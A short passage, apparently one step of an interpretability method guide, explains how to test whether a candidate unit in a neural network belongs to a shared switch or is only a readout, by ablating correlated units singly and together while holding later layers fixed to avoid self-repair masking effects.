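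**3. Look for other units that carry the same switch.** Find units whose activations rise and fall with the candidate's, and change them one at a time, then together. Repeat the test with later layers held at their normal values, because self-repair in those layers can hide an effect. If the later units respond only when the whole group changes, the candidate is part of a shared switch. It isn't necessary on its own, though a claim about its connections may still hold. If the later units don't respond even to the group change, the candidate is probably a readout, meaning that its activation shows which mode the model is in but something else sets the mode.
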